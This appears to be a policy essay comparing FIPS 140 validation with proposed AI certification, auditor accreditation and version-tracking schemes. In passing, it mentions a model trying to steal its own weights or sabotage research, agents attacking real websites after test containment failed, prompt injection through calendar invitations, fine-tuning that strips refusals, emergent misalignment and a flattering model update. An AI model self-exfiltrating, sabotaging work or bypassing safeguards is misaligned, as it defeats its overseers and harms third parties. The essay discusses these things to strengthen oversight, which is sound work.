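*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers a company could stop from stealing its model weights. SL1 is meant to stop amateurs, SL2 professional hackers looking for easy targets, and SL3 criminal syndicates and insiders. SL4 is meant to withstand the ordinary operations of the most capable institutions, mainly state agencies, and SL5 their highest-priority operations.

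Thiergart and colleagues are turning the top level, SL5, into a standard and published a preliminary draft in 2026. They compare the SL5 attacker to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, who spend years on an operation with state infrastructure and up to $1 billion. If each person worked 2,000 hours a year for two years, the total would be 4 million hours, compared with 6,000 at the top of the illustrative scale for the email assistant. No laboratory could stage such an attack, so evidence for SL5 has to come mainly from the design of the company's defences.

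In the draft, the developer keeps its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections. Within that network, "weight enclaves" hold the weights and run only code that the developer has tested and signed. Each enclave is in a single facility, built to rules adapted from those for US rooms that hold classified information. Staff go through one of five grades of vetting, and two people must authorize critical operations on the models. Like NIST's AI overlays, the draft adds these controls to SP 800-53, so a company that already follows that catalogue can see what is new.

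Data sent between facilities must pass through two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers and each validated at FIPS 140-3 level 3 or higher. The second device should protect the data if the first has a flaw. As with an aircraft's runtime monitor, this works only if the two don't fail for the same reason. The ROCA flaw reached many certified products through one shared library, so a developer would need to check whether the devices share components, even if their suppliers differ.

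Level 3 is also a modest requirement when the attacker is a state. NIST designed FIPS 140 to make attacks unprofitable, which may not deter a state. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether long-distance links can withstand attacks by states, even with several validated devices in series. They require large transfers between enclaves to go on encrypted physical media, which might make it impractical to train one model at several sites.

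SL5 is so far a target rather than a certification, and Thiergart and colleagues want it to be achievable by 2028 or 2029. The company's own chief security officer or site security manager would accredit the secure facilities, so SL5 wouldn't by itself give outsiders an independent check. Thiergart and colleagues also recognise that a model might try to steal its own weights or sabotage research, but they leave measures specific to that threat for later versions of the draft.

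### Why developers' own levels are not certificates

Some developers assign levels to their own models. A capability level describes how dangerous a model's abilities are, and a safeguard level describes the protections the developer applies in response. Developers often connect the two with if-then commitments. For example, a developer might promise that if a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer will release it only with safeguards that testers have failed to bypass.

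Unlike a higher FIPS 140 level, a higher capability level is a warning. A safeguard level is more like a certification level, but the developer normally writes the criteria, chooses the tests, judges the results and can later change the rules. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, says that such commitments are often relatively vague and lack extensive justification. He defends them as early versions that companies can try out and improve, as they do with products, because waiting for mature research could take decades. He thinks critics should focus less on the lack of rigour and more on how often companies revise the commitments and whether they resolve the open questions.

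That is a reasonable defence of the commitments as a way to learn, but it also explains why they can't serve as certificates. Buyers can compare two certified products only if an evaluator judged both against the same published criteria, and each developer's level 3 may mean something different. An outside auditor could still certify the narrower process claim that a developer followed a named version of its own policy when it released a particular model. The AAL-2 example conclusion includes a claim of this kind. That would be useful to know, but a company with a weak policy could earn the certificate as easily as one with a strong policy.

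### Levels based on possible harm

The Austrian inspection company TÜV Austria has a scheme for ordinary machine learning applications. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder and colleagues, 2021) describes the scheme's audit catalogue, which has about 200 requirements and four criticality levels.

| Level | Examples of what a failure could do | What the developer must show |
|---|---|---|
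| 1 | No injury, loss of confidential data or ethical concern | Basic competence |
| 2 | Limited and temporary injury; temporary loss of non-critical services | Industry standards and current best practice |
| 3 | Death or permanent disability; attackers take control of the system | Great care, with methods beyond industry standards |
| 4 | Many deaths; permanent environmental damage | The same, with formal validation of every component |

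The worst possible harm of any kind determines the level. FIPS 140 grades protection rather than harm, so a module's overall level is the lowest of its ratings. Both choices are cautious. The email assistant would probably be at level 3, since an attacker might take control of it through prompt injection.

From level 2, the application must pass a field test on entirely new data in realistic conditions, and from level 3 an independent party must supervise that test. At every level, the auditors check that the measure of success makes sense. Winter and colleagues give the example of a test for an illness that affects 1 per cent of patients. A model that calls every patient healthy would be 99 per cent accurate but would detect no cases. An email filter that never blocks anything would have the same accuracy if 1 per cent of drafts contained leaks.

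In 2021 the catalogue covered only levels 1 and 2, so the assistant would have been ineligible. It also excluded reinforcement learning, which developers commonly use to train language models. Level 4 may be unattainable for any learned component, because Winter and colleagues consider it impossible to prove mathematically that a trained model is correct. They also say it is often better for auditors to check that a process exists than to verify that the process is correct, which makes audits practical but weakens the certificate.

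### Ratings that begin with access

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, propose a broader assessment that runs from the decision to build an AI system to its monitoring in use. The assessors interview everyone from managers to end users, collect data, code and documents, and grade each stage twice, once for how the team worked and once for the result. They then give the whole system one of four ratings:

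1. The assessors did not have enough access to judge it.
2. They had enough access, and the system falls short of basic industry expectations.
3. It meets basic expectations, but the assessors lack evidence that it follows best practice.
4. It follows best practice and the most advanced industry standards.

The first rating is a good idea because it separates an inconclusive assessment from a failed one, and a company can't get a better rating by withholding evidence.

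Kim and colleagues tried the method on two systems. One was a document-labelling tool that a large company had already shut down, and the other helped a public agency allocate housing assistance. They interviewed four people about the first and seven about the second. Managers had pushed for the labelling tool partly to show that the business was doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it was feasible. The developers had not consulted its intended users enough, and one designer described it as "building something that no one was asking for". A user of the housing system wanted to know how it affected people but had no way to find out. Testing the models alone would probably not have revealed these problems.

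Six outside experts generally found the method thorough and easy to learn. But one considered it too general, another thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI, and a third couldn't imagine any organization they had worked with submitting to it.

The trials were only a partial test because Kim and colleagues did not collect the systems' data, performance results or documentation. They had interviews but little direct evidence of outcomes. On a strict reading of their own scale, both systems might have deserved the first rating. The researchers call the evidence exploratory and say that only long-term studies could show whether the method improves AI systems.

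### Comparing the proposals

| Scheme | What it grades | What a higher level means | Does testing deepen with the level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Assurance Levels | An audit, usually of a whole company | The auditors are more confident in their conclusion | Yes |
| RAND's security levels and the SL5 draft | Protection of weights and other secrets | The company can withstand a stronger attacker | Not necessarily, because the level is defined by the attacker |
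| Developers' capability levels | A model's abilities | The model could do more harm | The developer decides |
| Developers' safeguard levels | Protections around a model | The protections are stronger | The developer decides |
| TÜV Austria's criticality levels | An application's possible harm | A failure would be worse, so the requirements are stricter | Yes |
| Kim and colleagues' ratings | An application and how a team built it | The practices are better, once access is adequate | No, the assessment is the same for every rating |

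An unexplained "level 3" could therefore mean a trustworthy audit, a company that can keep out criminal syndicates, or an application that could kill someone. More than one of these can be true at once, so a certificate could report them separately, but averaging them into one grade would be meaningless.

None of the levels sets a maximum failure rate. The email assistant could run on a model from a developer with a favourable AAL-3 audit and SL5 security and still leak one letter in every hundred replies, so a buyer who cares about leaks would need a separate behavioural claim.

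## Who would test AI systems, and who would require the certificate?

FIPS 140 validation matters to vendors because accredited laboratories do the testing, a government body reviews their reports, and US agencies that need cryptography may buy only validated modules. By late 2026, several bodies had begun to accredit or register AI testers. Government review of individual test reports was mostly still a proposal, and no comparable purchasing rule backed any of the main AI schemes.

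### Accrediting the testers

In May 2026, Singapore announced a programme to accredit firms that test AI systems, and planned to open it by the end of September. According to The Straits Times' *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026), the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of a government agency, will check that a firm is technically competent, in good standing, financially sustainable and ready to operate. It will judge competence partly against a government guide that sets out five main risks of language models, the tests for each and how to interpret the results. Accreditation is free, and interested firms include PwC and Ernst & Young as well as specialist testers.

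Alex Leung, co-founder of one of those specialists, Vulcan, said that many testers may only run public benchmarks or generic jailbreak prompts against a client's system. Such a tester might never try the calendar invitations that could bypass the email assistant's filter. Accreditation could exclude firms that run only these generic tests. But Leung also said that proper tests have to fit the application, its tools and its data. Two accredited firms might therefore test the same assistant quite differently, whereas FIPS 140 laboratories all work from the same list of assertions.

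In September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills to regulate AI auditors, described in Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). AB 1405 creates a register of auditors, and from 2029 nobody in California may sell or carry out a "covered" audit without registering. A covered audit examines the controls, processes or systems that an AI product needs in order to comply with state law, so a laboratory that only measured how often the email assistant leaks mail might fall outside the rule. Mondaq gives two deadlines for opening the register, 1 May and 1 December 2027.

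To register, an auditor supplies its contact details, any accreditations it holds, the laws it audits against and a written procedure that refers to recognised standards. Mondaq mentions no exam like the one FIPS 140 testers must pass. The independence rules are more demanding. An auditor may not have an interest that would be expected to impair its objectivity, or evaluate its own earlier work. It also may not assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, had material responsibility at the audited company for the subject of the audit. Each report must describe the audit's limitations.

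The other law, SB 813, adds a voluntary tier of "independent verification organizations" (IVOs). An auditor earns this status by showing that it can assess AI risks and identify suitable metrics and methods. The state's Government Operations Agency has until May 2027 to publish the criteria, so it is not yet clear how hard the status will be to get. The agency must also let companies reuse earlier audits done against similar requirements, after a check for gaps. This saves money, but some of those audits, such as ISO 42001 audits, examine how a company manages AI and provide little evidence about how its product behaves.

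California's two tiers therefore grade auditors, and the products an IVO audits receive no level. An earlier version of SB 813 came closer to tiered certification. According to the California Assembly's Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, that version would have had a state commission write minimum standards, based on existing law, and advanced standards for systems that substantially exceeded the minimum.

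### What BSI offers

The British Standards Institution (BSI) already sells assessments of AI products. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes three schemes that BSI announced in October 2026.

| Scheme | What BSI examines | What the customer receives |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk biometric systems | Technical documents, quality management and, where applicable, the model's abilities and data | Preparation for an EU conformity assessment, until BSI has the authority to carry one out |
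| Applications built on language models | Correctness, factual consistency, relevance, toxicity and quality of summaries | An evaluation of the results, strengths and areas for improvement |
| Risk management for one product | How well the developer identifies and controls the product's risks | A certificate, a technical report and the BSI Mark of Trust |

The language model scheme suits the email assistant in one respect, because BSI tests the finished application, including the customer's own data, instructions and guardrails. But the measures Biometric Update describes don't cover leaks between customers or resistance to a determined attacker. The Mark of Trust scheme examines how the vendor manages risk, but a buyer who saw the mark on the assistant could easily assume that BSI had measured how the assistant behaves.

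Biometric Update sensibly recommends asking what an assessment covers, which requirements it applies, who carries it out and who will recognise the certificate. Buyers of cryptographic modules can look up all four answers in NIST's public database, so a certificate helps them more than it helps a buyer who has to ask.

### When the test itself causes harm

Testing an AI system can harm people outside the laboratory, whereas testing an encryption card is unlikely to harm anything but the card. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that in 2026, AI agents attacked business and government websites during tests of their hacking ability. In some of the year's incidents, outside evaluators had misconfigured the test, so a model that was meant to attack a practice target could reach real companies.

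Accreditation for this kind of work should therefore cover containment as well as skill. Before each test, a laboratory could have somebody other than the test's designer confirm that the model cannot reach the internet, or can reach only listed addresses. A person with the authority to stop the test could watch it run. The laboratory would also have to report escapes and carry enough insurance to compensate the victims. None of this appears in the Straits Times' summary of Singapore's criteria or in Mondaq's list of what California's auditors must supply, although later rules could add it.

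Containment should also become stricter as the level rises. At the higher levels of the illustrative scale for the email assistant, the laboratory holds the weights and may retrain the model, so an escape could do more damage. The laboratory would also have to protect the weights from theft about as well as the developer does.

A tightly sealed test looks less like normal use, so a model may find it easier to recognise as a test. A sensible compromise would be to put realistic copies of websites and mail servers inside the sealed network. Accreditation could also be specific to a type of test, so that a firm with good linguists but no secure network could test an assistant's replies but not its hacking ability.

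### Who reads the reports?

California's new laws give the state a weaker role than the FIPS 140 reviewers have. IVOs must send the agency and the legislature an annual summary of their methods, funding and governance. Registered auditors must keep their reports for ten years, and the agency may investigate alleged violations. Mondaq describes no routine review of individual reports, so a careless audit might be discovered only after somebody complained.

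Few governments are ready to do more. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, used public information up to August 2026 to assess how prepared 24 countries were to govern frontier AI. Most were relatively strong in institutions and organisation but weaker in technical evaluation, verification and compliance. A new regulator could therefore have the power to question a laboratory's report long before it had the staff to do so.

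### What the law requires

The European Union comes closest to compulsory certification. Under its AI Act, some high-risk systems, including certain biometric ones, will need an independent conformity assessment before they go on sale. The EU has postponed the deadline for high-risk systems in areas such as biometrics from August 2026 to December 2027, and the deadline for AI built into products with their own safety rules to August 2028. Only a designated "notified body" may carry out these assessments. BSI is still seeking that status. DEKRA, a German testing company, has accreditation from the Dutch authorities for the same biometric categories but has not announced its designation either.

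The AI Act sorts systems by risk to decide which rules apply, and a system then either meets those rules or doesn't. The email assistant would probably not need an independent assessment, because answering a company's mail is not normally a high-risk use.

U.S. states have moved faster than the federal government. Illinois SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, and the bill originally required independent audits from 2030. Its supporters dropped the audits to answer opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Neither of the laws Governor Newsom signed in 2026 requires a company to have an audit.

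At the federal level, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord in September 2026 that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company that dismissed its auditor would not be breaking the law. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would make testing a legal requirement. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) relay a report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that one of the bill's authors was rewriting it to add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. The new version would override state laws only where they were less strict. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes.

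### Could buyers create the demand?

FIPS 140 shows that a government can make certification matter without requiring it of everyone, by buying only what has been certified. The closest AI example may be an order that California Governor Newsom signed in March 2026. *Newsom signs order requiring AI companies to prevent misuse* (Fredly, 2026) reports that the order gave state agencies 120 days to recommend new certifications for companies that want the state's business. A recommendation is not a purchasing rule, but the state has a practical reason to adopt one, because the same order tells agencies to give employees access to "vetted" AI tools (Governor of California, 2026), and someone has to vet them.

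Private buyers also have a reason to want certificates. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) applies George Akerlof's idea of a "market for lemons", where buyers can't tell good products from bad ones and so discount them all. Suppose half of all email assistants are careful products worth $100 a month to a buyer, and half are careless ones worth $40. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most $70. If a careful assistant costs $80 a month to provide, its vendor loses money and leaves the market, and only careless assistants remain. If buyers trusted a certificate, the careful vendor could charge $100 and would still make a profit if certification cost less than $20 a month per customer.

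Papakonstantinou and colleagues consider publishing test results a poor substitute. A company that documents its product's weaknesses gives material to competitors and to anyone who wants to sue it, a risk it can avoid by saying little. Investors can't easily fill the gap either. In a survey of 56 people who work in venture capital, 73 per cent agreed that companies with stronger responsible AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14 per cent rated their own ability to assess AI risk as good.

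Papakonstantinou and colleagues want certificates to cover benefits as well as harms. For the email assistant, a certificate might include evidence that customers get their problems solved sooner. Buyers would like to know this, but the benefit should be certified as a separate claim, because a quick and helpful assistant can still leak emails.

The law can also create demand through liability. Under SB 813, if somebody sues a company over harm from an AI model, the fact that the company had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq notes that the exact meaning is unclear. A vendor might pay for an audit hoping for a better outcome in court, but it would have little reason to choose a thorough one unless courts looked at what the auditor had done.

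### California's November recommendations

Newsom also asked for advice on going further. The Government Operations Agency wrote the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, after consulting the state's emergency services office and four outside experts. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the main proposals. The state would set baseline standards, and AI companies would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit recursive self-improvement.

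Together, the proposals would give California most of what supports FIPS 140. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (2026), licensed IVOs would turn the state's standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings. Officials could then check each IVO's work, as the FIPS 140 reviewers do with laboratories. Unlike those laboratories, the IVOs would write the test procedures themselves, so the same product might pass one IVO's tests and fail another's unless the state compared the tests.

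CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state could revoke the licence of an IVO that lacked independence or expertise. The report also suggests that officials consider assigning evaluations to auditors. A surcharge on audit fees would help pay for a public computing service. The surcharge could work if audits were compulsory, but it would discourage companies from having them under a voluntary scheme.

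The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts. They also cover only catastrophic risk, which state law defines as a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage or theft. They would not cover the email assistant. The report's coauthors argue that once the state has credentialed auditors for catastrophic risk, it will be easier to evaluate models for other harms. The auditors' independence and record-keeping would plausibly carry over, but testing whether a model helps with biological weapons requires different skills from testing whether it leaks letters.

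### Should developers pay their own auditors?

One of the four experts, Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, had proposed licensed private regulators in 2023 with Jack Clark of Anthropic. Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, has made a similar case. Scholl, who criticises the idea, summarises it in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*. The government decides which outcomes are acceptable and licenses IVOs to check for them. Developers choose an IVO and, in return for certification, get some protection from lawsuits. An IVO can lose its licence if its clients fall short.

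This arrangement is attractive because officials decide how much risk to accept, a political question, while specialists compete to find better ways of measuring it. Freedman argues that this would "insulate the facts" from politics. Hadfield and Clark would also let the private regulator impose meaningful penalties. Scholl points out that Fathom's version lacks such penalties, so an IVO could punish a developer only by giving up its own revenue.

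Scholl compares IVOs with the credit-rating agencies that helped to cause the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans. If one agency seemed likely to refuse the top rating, the bank could go to a more lenient one. The government recognized the agencies, but a strict agency would have lost business immediately, while the penalties for bad ratings came about a decade later and were never large enough to threaten the agencies' survival.

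Letting vendors shop around for a laboratory makes an unsafe assistant much more likely to pass, even if every auditor is honest. Suppose each laboratory has an independent 80 per cent chance of failing an unsafe assistant. The assistant's chance of passing is 20 per cent if the vendor is assigned one laboratory, but rises to 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent, if the vendor can try five and publish only the best result.

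Scholl adds that buyers may not push for stricter audits. Someone who buys a building wants it to meet the fire code because they would suffer in a fire. But if an AI agent attacks a stranger's website, the company that bought the agent may lose very little. The argument is weaker for the email assistant, because its buyer would have to answer to its own customers after a leak. A voluntary market may therefore work better for certificates about harm to buyers than for those about harm to everyone else.

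A METR employee told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators worry about whether developers will give them access again. The company that provides access may also provide funding. Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that OpenAI paid for the computing credits METR used in its inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, and puts the cost of one investigation at $400,000 in tokens. That doesn't show that METR softened its findings, but few non-profits could afford such an inquiry without the developer's help.

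### The proposed remedies

The most complete proposal is in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers and decide which auditor examined which company. Anthropic has also endorsed pooling the money. The clearinghouse's fees would be optional, however, so a developer that disliked its auditors could presumably leave.

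Others focus on what auditors are allowed to examine and report. More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter urging developers to use several evaluation groups, give them the same access as the developer's own safety staff, and leave them full editorial control. Caroline Siegel-Singh, who co-wrote the clearinghouse proposal, also wants evaluators to share their work so that others can judge its quality.

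| Remedy | How it would help | What it would leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fees | An auditor's income no longer depends on pleasing one client | The developer still controls access |
| Assigned auditors | A developer can't look for a lenient one | A developer can leave a voluntary scheme |
| Licences the state can revoke | A careless auditor risks its whole business | Bad work may take years to come to light |
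| Several evaluators with deep access | One auditor's silence is less likely to hide a problem | The work costs more and exposes more secrets |
| Shared methods and results | Other experts can spot weak testing | Some findings are too dangerous or confidential to publish |

A legal requirement would stop developers from leaving, but they might then do only the minimum. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do this when they have an assessment only because the law requires it. Bauer-Kahan, by contrast, worries that voluntary tests may be a performance to reassure the public. Both could be right, and a law with several levels might help, because the lowest level would stop companies from avoiding tests altogether and the higher ones would reward those that did more.

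Scholl accepts that random assignment was part of the solution discussed for rating agencies, but says it would remove the competition that is supposed to improve AI testing. This seems too pessimistic. The government could assign more work to the laboratories that do best in blind tests with planted faults, so that they compete to find faults rather than to please developers.

Under FIPS 140, the vendor chooses and pays the laboratory, but the algorithm tests leave little room for judgement. A laboratory testing an AI system has to decide which attacks to try, how long to keep trying and whether an ambiguous reply counts as a leak. A laboratory that wants to please the vendor could be lenient in each of these decisions, so an AI scheme needs stricter rules than FIPS 140 on who chooses the laboratory.

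## How long does a certificate hold when the model changes?

A FIPS 140 certificate covers only the exact versions that the laboratory tested. If a vendor repairs a security flaw in its encryption card, a US agency that must use validated cryptography has to choose between the certified card with the known flaw and the repaired card, which has no certificate.

In *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* (2016), NIST generally advises agencies to install the patch quickly and have the new version validated afterwards. It leaves the final decision to each agency, saying that it lacks both the information and the authority to decide. The advice is sensible but awkward to follow, because NIST also regards data encrypted by an unvalidated module as unprotected.

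### What a changed module has to go through

NIST's *FIPS 140-3 CMVP Management Manual* lists twelve kinds of submission, including the initial one. These seven show how the work required depends on the change.

| What has changed | Type of submission | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Contact details or grammar in the security policy | Vendor update | Administrative correction |
| Code or hardware, with no effect on security | Non-security-relevant | The laboratory confirms there is no effect and repeats the affected tests |
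| The operating system or processor underneath the module | Operational environment update | New algorithm tests and the full set of regression tests, which check that old functions still work |
| Nothing, but NIST can now test an algorithm it previously couldn't | Algorithm update | Algorithm tests, with no code changes allowed |
| Some security functions | Update | The laboratory reports how much has changed |
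| A flaw in the public list of known vulnerabilities (CVE) | CVE | Expedited review |
| Anything larger | Full submission | The same validation as for a new module |

The other five cover special cases, such as a new brand name or a different enclosure.

An "update" must change less than 30 per cent of the module's security features. NIST applies the limit separately to algorithms, sensitive parameters, services, self-tests and security states. If a vendor rewrites four of a card's ten self-tests, or 40 per cent, the card needs a full submission even if nothing else has changed.

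This rule would not work for a learned component. Retraining the email assistant's language model might change nearly all of its 200 billion weights slightly and hardly affect its replies, while raising the filter's threshold changes one number and could let many more leaks through. An AI scheme would have to classify changes by the claims they could affect, not by how much of the system changes.

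Once NIST validates a repaired module, it may remove the flawed version from the certificate, which has the same effect as revoking it. Agencies may not use a revoked module at all. On the day NIST approves the repaired version, the flawed card could therefore go from being the only validated version to being forbidden.

### How long vendors wait

An Amazon module spent at least 377 days on NIST's list of modules in process, according to sec-certs' *AWS Nitro Card Security Engine SSMAE*. An Intel module spent at least 341 days there, according to sec-certs' *Intel FNIC Control Plane Cryptographic Module*. Both joined the list in mid-2025.

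| Stage | Amazon module | Intel module |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a review to start | 329 days | 250 days |
| Under review | 25 days | 50 days |
| Laboratory answering questions | 9 days | 40 days |
| Reviewers considering the answers | 14 days | 1 day |
| Total | 377 days | 341 days |

These two vendors spent most of the delay waiting in the queue, so a less thorough review would have saved them little time unless it had also shortened the queue. The totals also leave out the laboratory's testing, which comes first. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* (2026) lists 233 modules under test in laboratories in June 2026, including one listed since August 2024.

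The queue seems to have shortened since. NIST's list for 30 November 2026 contains 181 modules and names 172 of them. Only 13 of the named modules were waiting for a review to start, and nine of those had been waiting for less than five weeks. The one waiting longest had been in that state since August 2025, but a review can't start until the laboratory pays a fee, so NIST may not be responsible for the delay. Another 52 modules were waiting for a laboratory to answer questions. The list gives only the date each module entered its current state, so it doesn't show total waiting times.

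Software developers often release a new version before reviewers have finished with the previous one. Geomys' *Go and FIPS 140 February update* (2026) reports that version 1.0.0 of the Go programming language's cryptographic module was still under review in February 2026, although its successor, version 1.26.0, had already passed its algorithm tests.

### Certificates with a shorter life

A normal FIPS 140-3 certificate is valid for five years. In June 2024, NIST began to issue interim certificates, valid for two years, to shorten the queue. For these, NIST does less checking itself and relies more on the laboratory's report. atsec's *The NCCoE's Automation of the CMVP* (2024) describes this as "reduced assurance". A vendor can convert an interim certificate to a full one with a further submission. Otherwise the certificate moves to the historical list after two years, according to HCAI's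 *FIPS 140 Validation*, a notice on a California state health agency's website.

atsec's *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* gave 1 December 2024 as the deadline for interim submissions and said that the queue was much improved. The Amazon and Intel modules joined it about six months later and still waited most of a year, so the improvement either didn't last or didn't reach everyone. An AI scheme could also issue interim certificates, but it should label them clearly. A buyer may reasonably accept less checking in return for a newer product, but only if the certificate makes that clear.

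A certificate can also lose its force because the requirements change, even if the product doesn't. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* set 21 September 2026 as the last day agencies could use FIPS 140-2 modules in new systems. After that date, the remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates were to move to the historical list, which allows agencies to use the modules only in existing systems.

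AI certificates need expiry dates too, because new attacks appear after the tests. Five years would be much too long for a claim about resistance to attack, but might be reasonable for one about which data the vendor used in training, because that does not change.

### Automating the review

NIST is trying to speed up validation without reducing the checking. *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (Celi, Calis et al., 2025) describes software that checks a laboratory's submission as soon as it arrives. The laboratory has to correct any contradictions before NIST accepts the submission, so a reviewer doesn't find them months later. The project also filters out tests that don't apply to a module's type and level, and keeps a machine-readable record of how the laboratory examined source code.

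A draft of the project's final results followed in April 2026 (Celi, Calis and colleagues, 2026). It presents these tools as demonstrated in a laboratory, so the results don't establish how much time the tools will save in practice. NIST was due to present its plan for adopting the system at a conference that month, according to atsec's *Updates on the Automated Cryptographic Module Validation Program at ICMC 2026*.

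Similar software could check that an AI laboratory had run the required number of trials on the right version. It could also repeat the ordinary behavioural tests whenever the vendor changed something. But it couldn't replace the experts who look for new attacks, and their work takes the longest.

### Small changes to a model can have large effects

In 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 and, 60 days later, Claude Opus 5.5. At that pace, a developer would release six more models in the time the Amazon module spent on NIST's list. Vendors that build on these models also change their prompts, filters and tools between releases.

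Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new examples, can undo tested behaviour. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. Training on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, made the model comply with nearly any harmful request. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also weakened its refusals, though less. The vendor of the email assistant could therefore damage the assistant's safety training by fine-tuning it to write in the company's tone of voice.

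The description of a change to a model may not reveal that the change is dangerous. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which it wrote insecure code without warning the user. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 per cent of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. The effect did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. A change report that said only "further training on programming examples" would fit both cases.

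A developer's own tests can miss such effects. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o days after releasing it because the model had become too flattering. OpenAI said its standard tests had looked good, although some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

These models are old, and newer ones may be more stable, but the evidence is strong enough that a scheme should treat any change to the weights as significant until tests show otherwise.

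### A certificate for exact files

The simplest remedy is for the certificate to list a hash (the short fingerprint described earlier) of everything the laboratory tested. For the email assistant, this means everything the vendor would keep under version control, from the weights to the filter's threshold. Anyone with the files could then check whether they match the ones the laboratory tested.

Each part should have its own hash. If one hash covered everything, correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions would look the same as replacing the language model. With separate hashes, a buyer could see that only the instructions had changed and that the claim about training data still applied.

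A hash doesn't cover services outside the boundary. If the assistant uses another company's calendar, that company could add a feature that emails invitations automatically, and none of the vendor's hashes would change. If the vendor rents its model from a provider and can't inspect the weights, the certificate would have to name a fixed version, and the provider would have to promise not to alter it.

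### Is the tested model the one that answers?

A company that uses a hosted assistant doesn't have the files, so it can't compute their hashes. Attestation could provide them. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key inside the processor. When the server starts, the processor hashes the software as it loads, and that software hashes the weights. The customer sends a random number, and the processor returns a signed statement containing the number and the hashes. The random number prevents the vendor from reusing an old statement. The customer checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key, then compares the hashes with those on the certificate.

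This depends on several assumptions:

- Nobody has extracted the processor's signing key.
- The measured software really uses the weights it hashed, and nothing can replace them afterwards.
- The customer's emails go to the server that signed the statement. A vendor could otherwise attest one server and answer from another.

The laboratory can check the second assumption by examining the software. The third assumption holds if the signed statement also contains the encryption key for the customer's connection, because then only that server can read the emails.

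The first assumption is the weakest. *TEE.fail* (2025) extracted signing keys from processors with up-to-date protection by observing traffic between the processor and its memory, using equipment costing less than $1,000. Someone with such a key can sign false statements. The attack requires physical access to the server, so the weakness may be acceptable when the concern is a remote hacker. It is serious here because the customer wants to check the vendor, which has physical access to its own servers.

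Attestation would therefore be more convincing if an independent data centre held the hardware, or if the laboratory sealed the servers and inspected them without warning. Careless mistakes are probably more common than fraud, and attestation would catch them even on the vendor's premises, for example when an update reached only some servers.

Customers can also compare replies. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin describe a statistical test of whether two sets of replies come from the same model. They applied it to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave replies distributed differently from those of Meta's published weights. A company may compress a model to save money, so a difference doesn't establish dishonesty, but a certificate for the original weights wouldn't cover the compressed version. The test needs no special hardware,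 but it could easily miss a change that affects only rare inputs, such as a backdoor.

### Three changes to the email assistant

Suppose the assistant holds a level 3 certificate on the illustrative scale, after 29,956 replies and 500 hours of expert attacks without a leak. The vendor then wants to make three changes.

The first is a new language model, so the laboratory has to repeat both kinds of test. At ten replies a second, the ordinary emails take about 50 minutes. A team of 12 experts needs just over five working days for the attacks. That is manageable every 60 days. At level 4, however, the attacks would take the same team about three months, so the next model would come out before the laboratory could issue the certificate. While the level 4 tests continue, the vendor could offer the new model with a level 3 certificate, and customers who need level 4 could keep the old model.

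Some of the evidence would still apply. If the server code hasn't changed, every reply still passes through the filter. A proof that the server gives the model only one customer's mail would also hold for any new weights. The vendor doesn't have to prove such protections again with every release, which is another reason to put them in conventional code.

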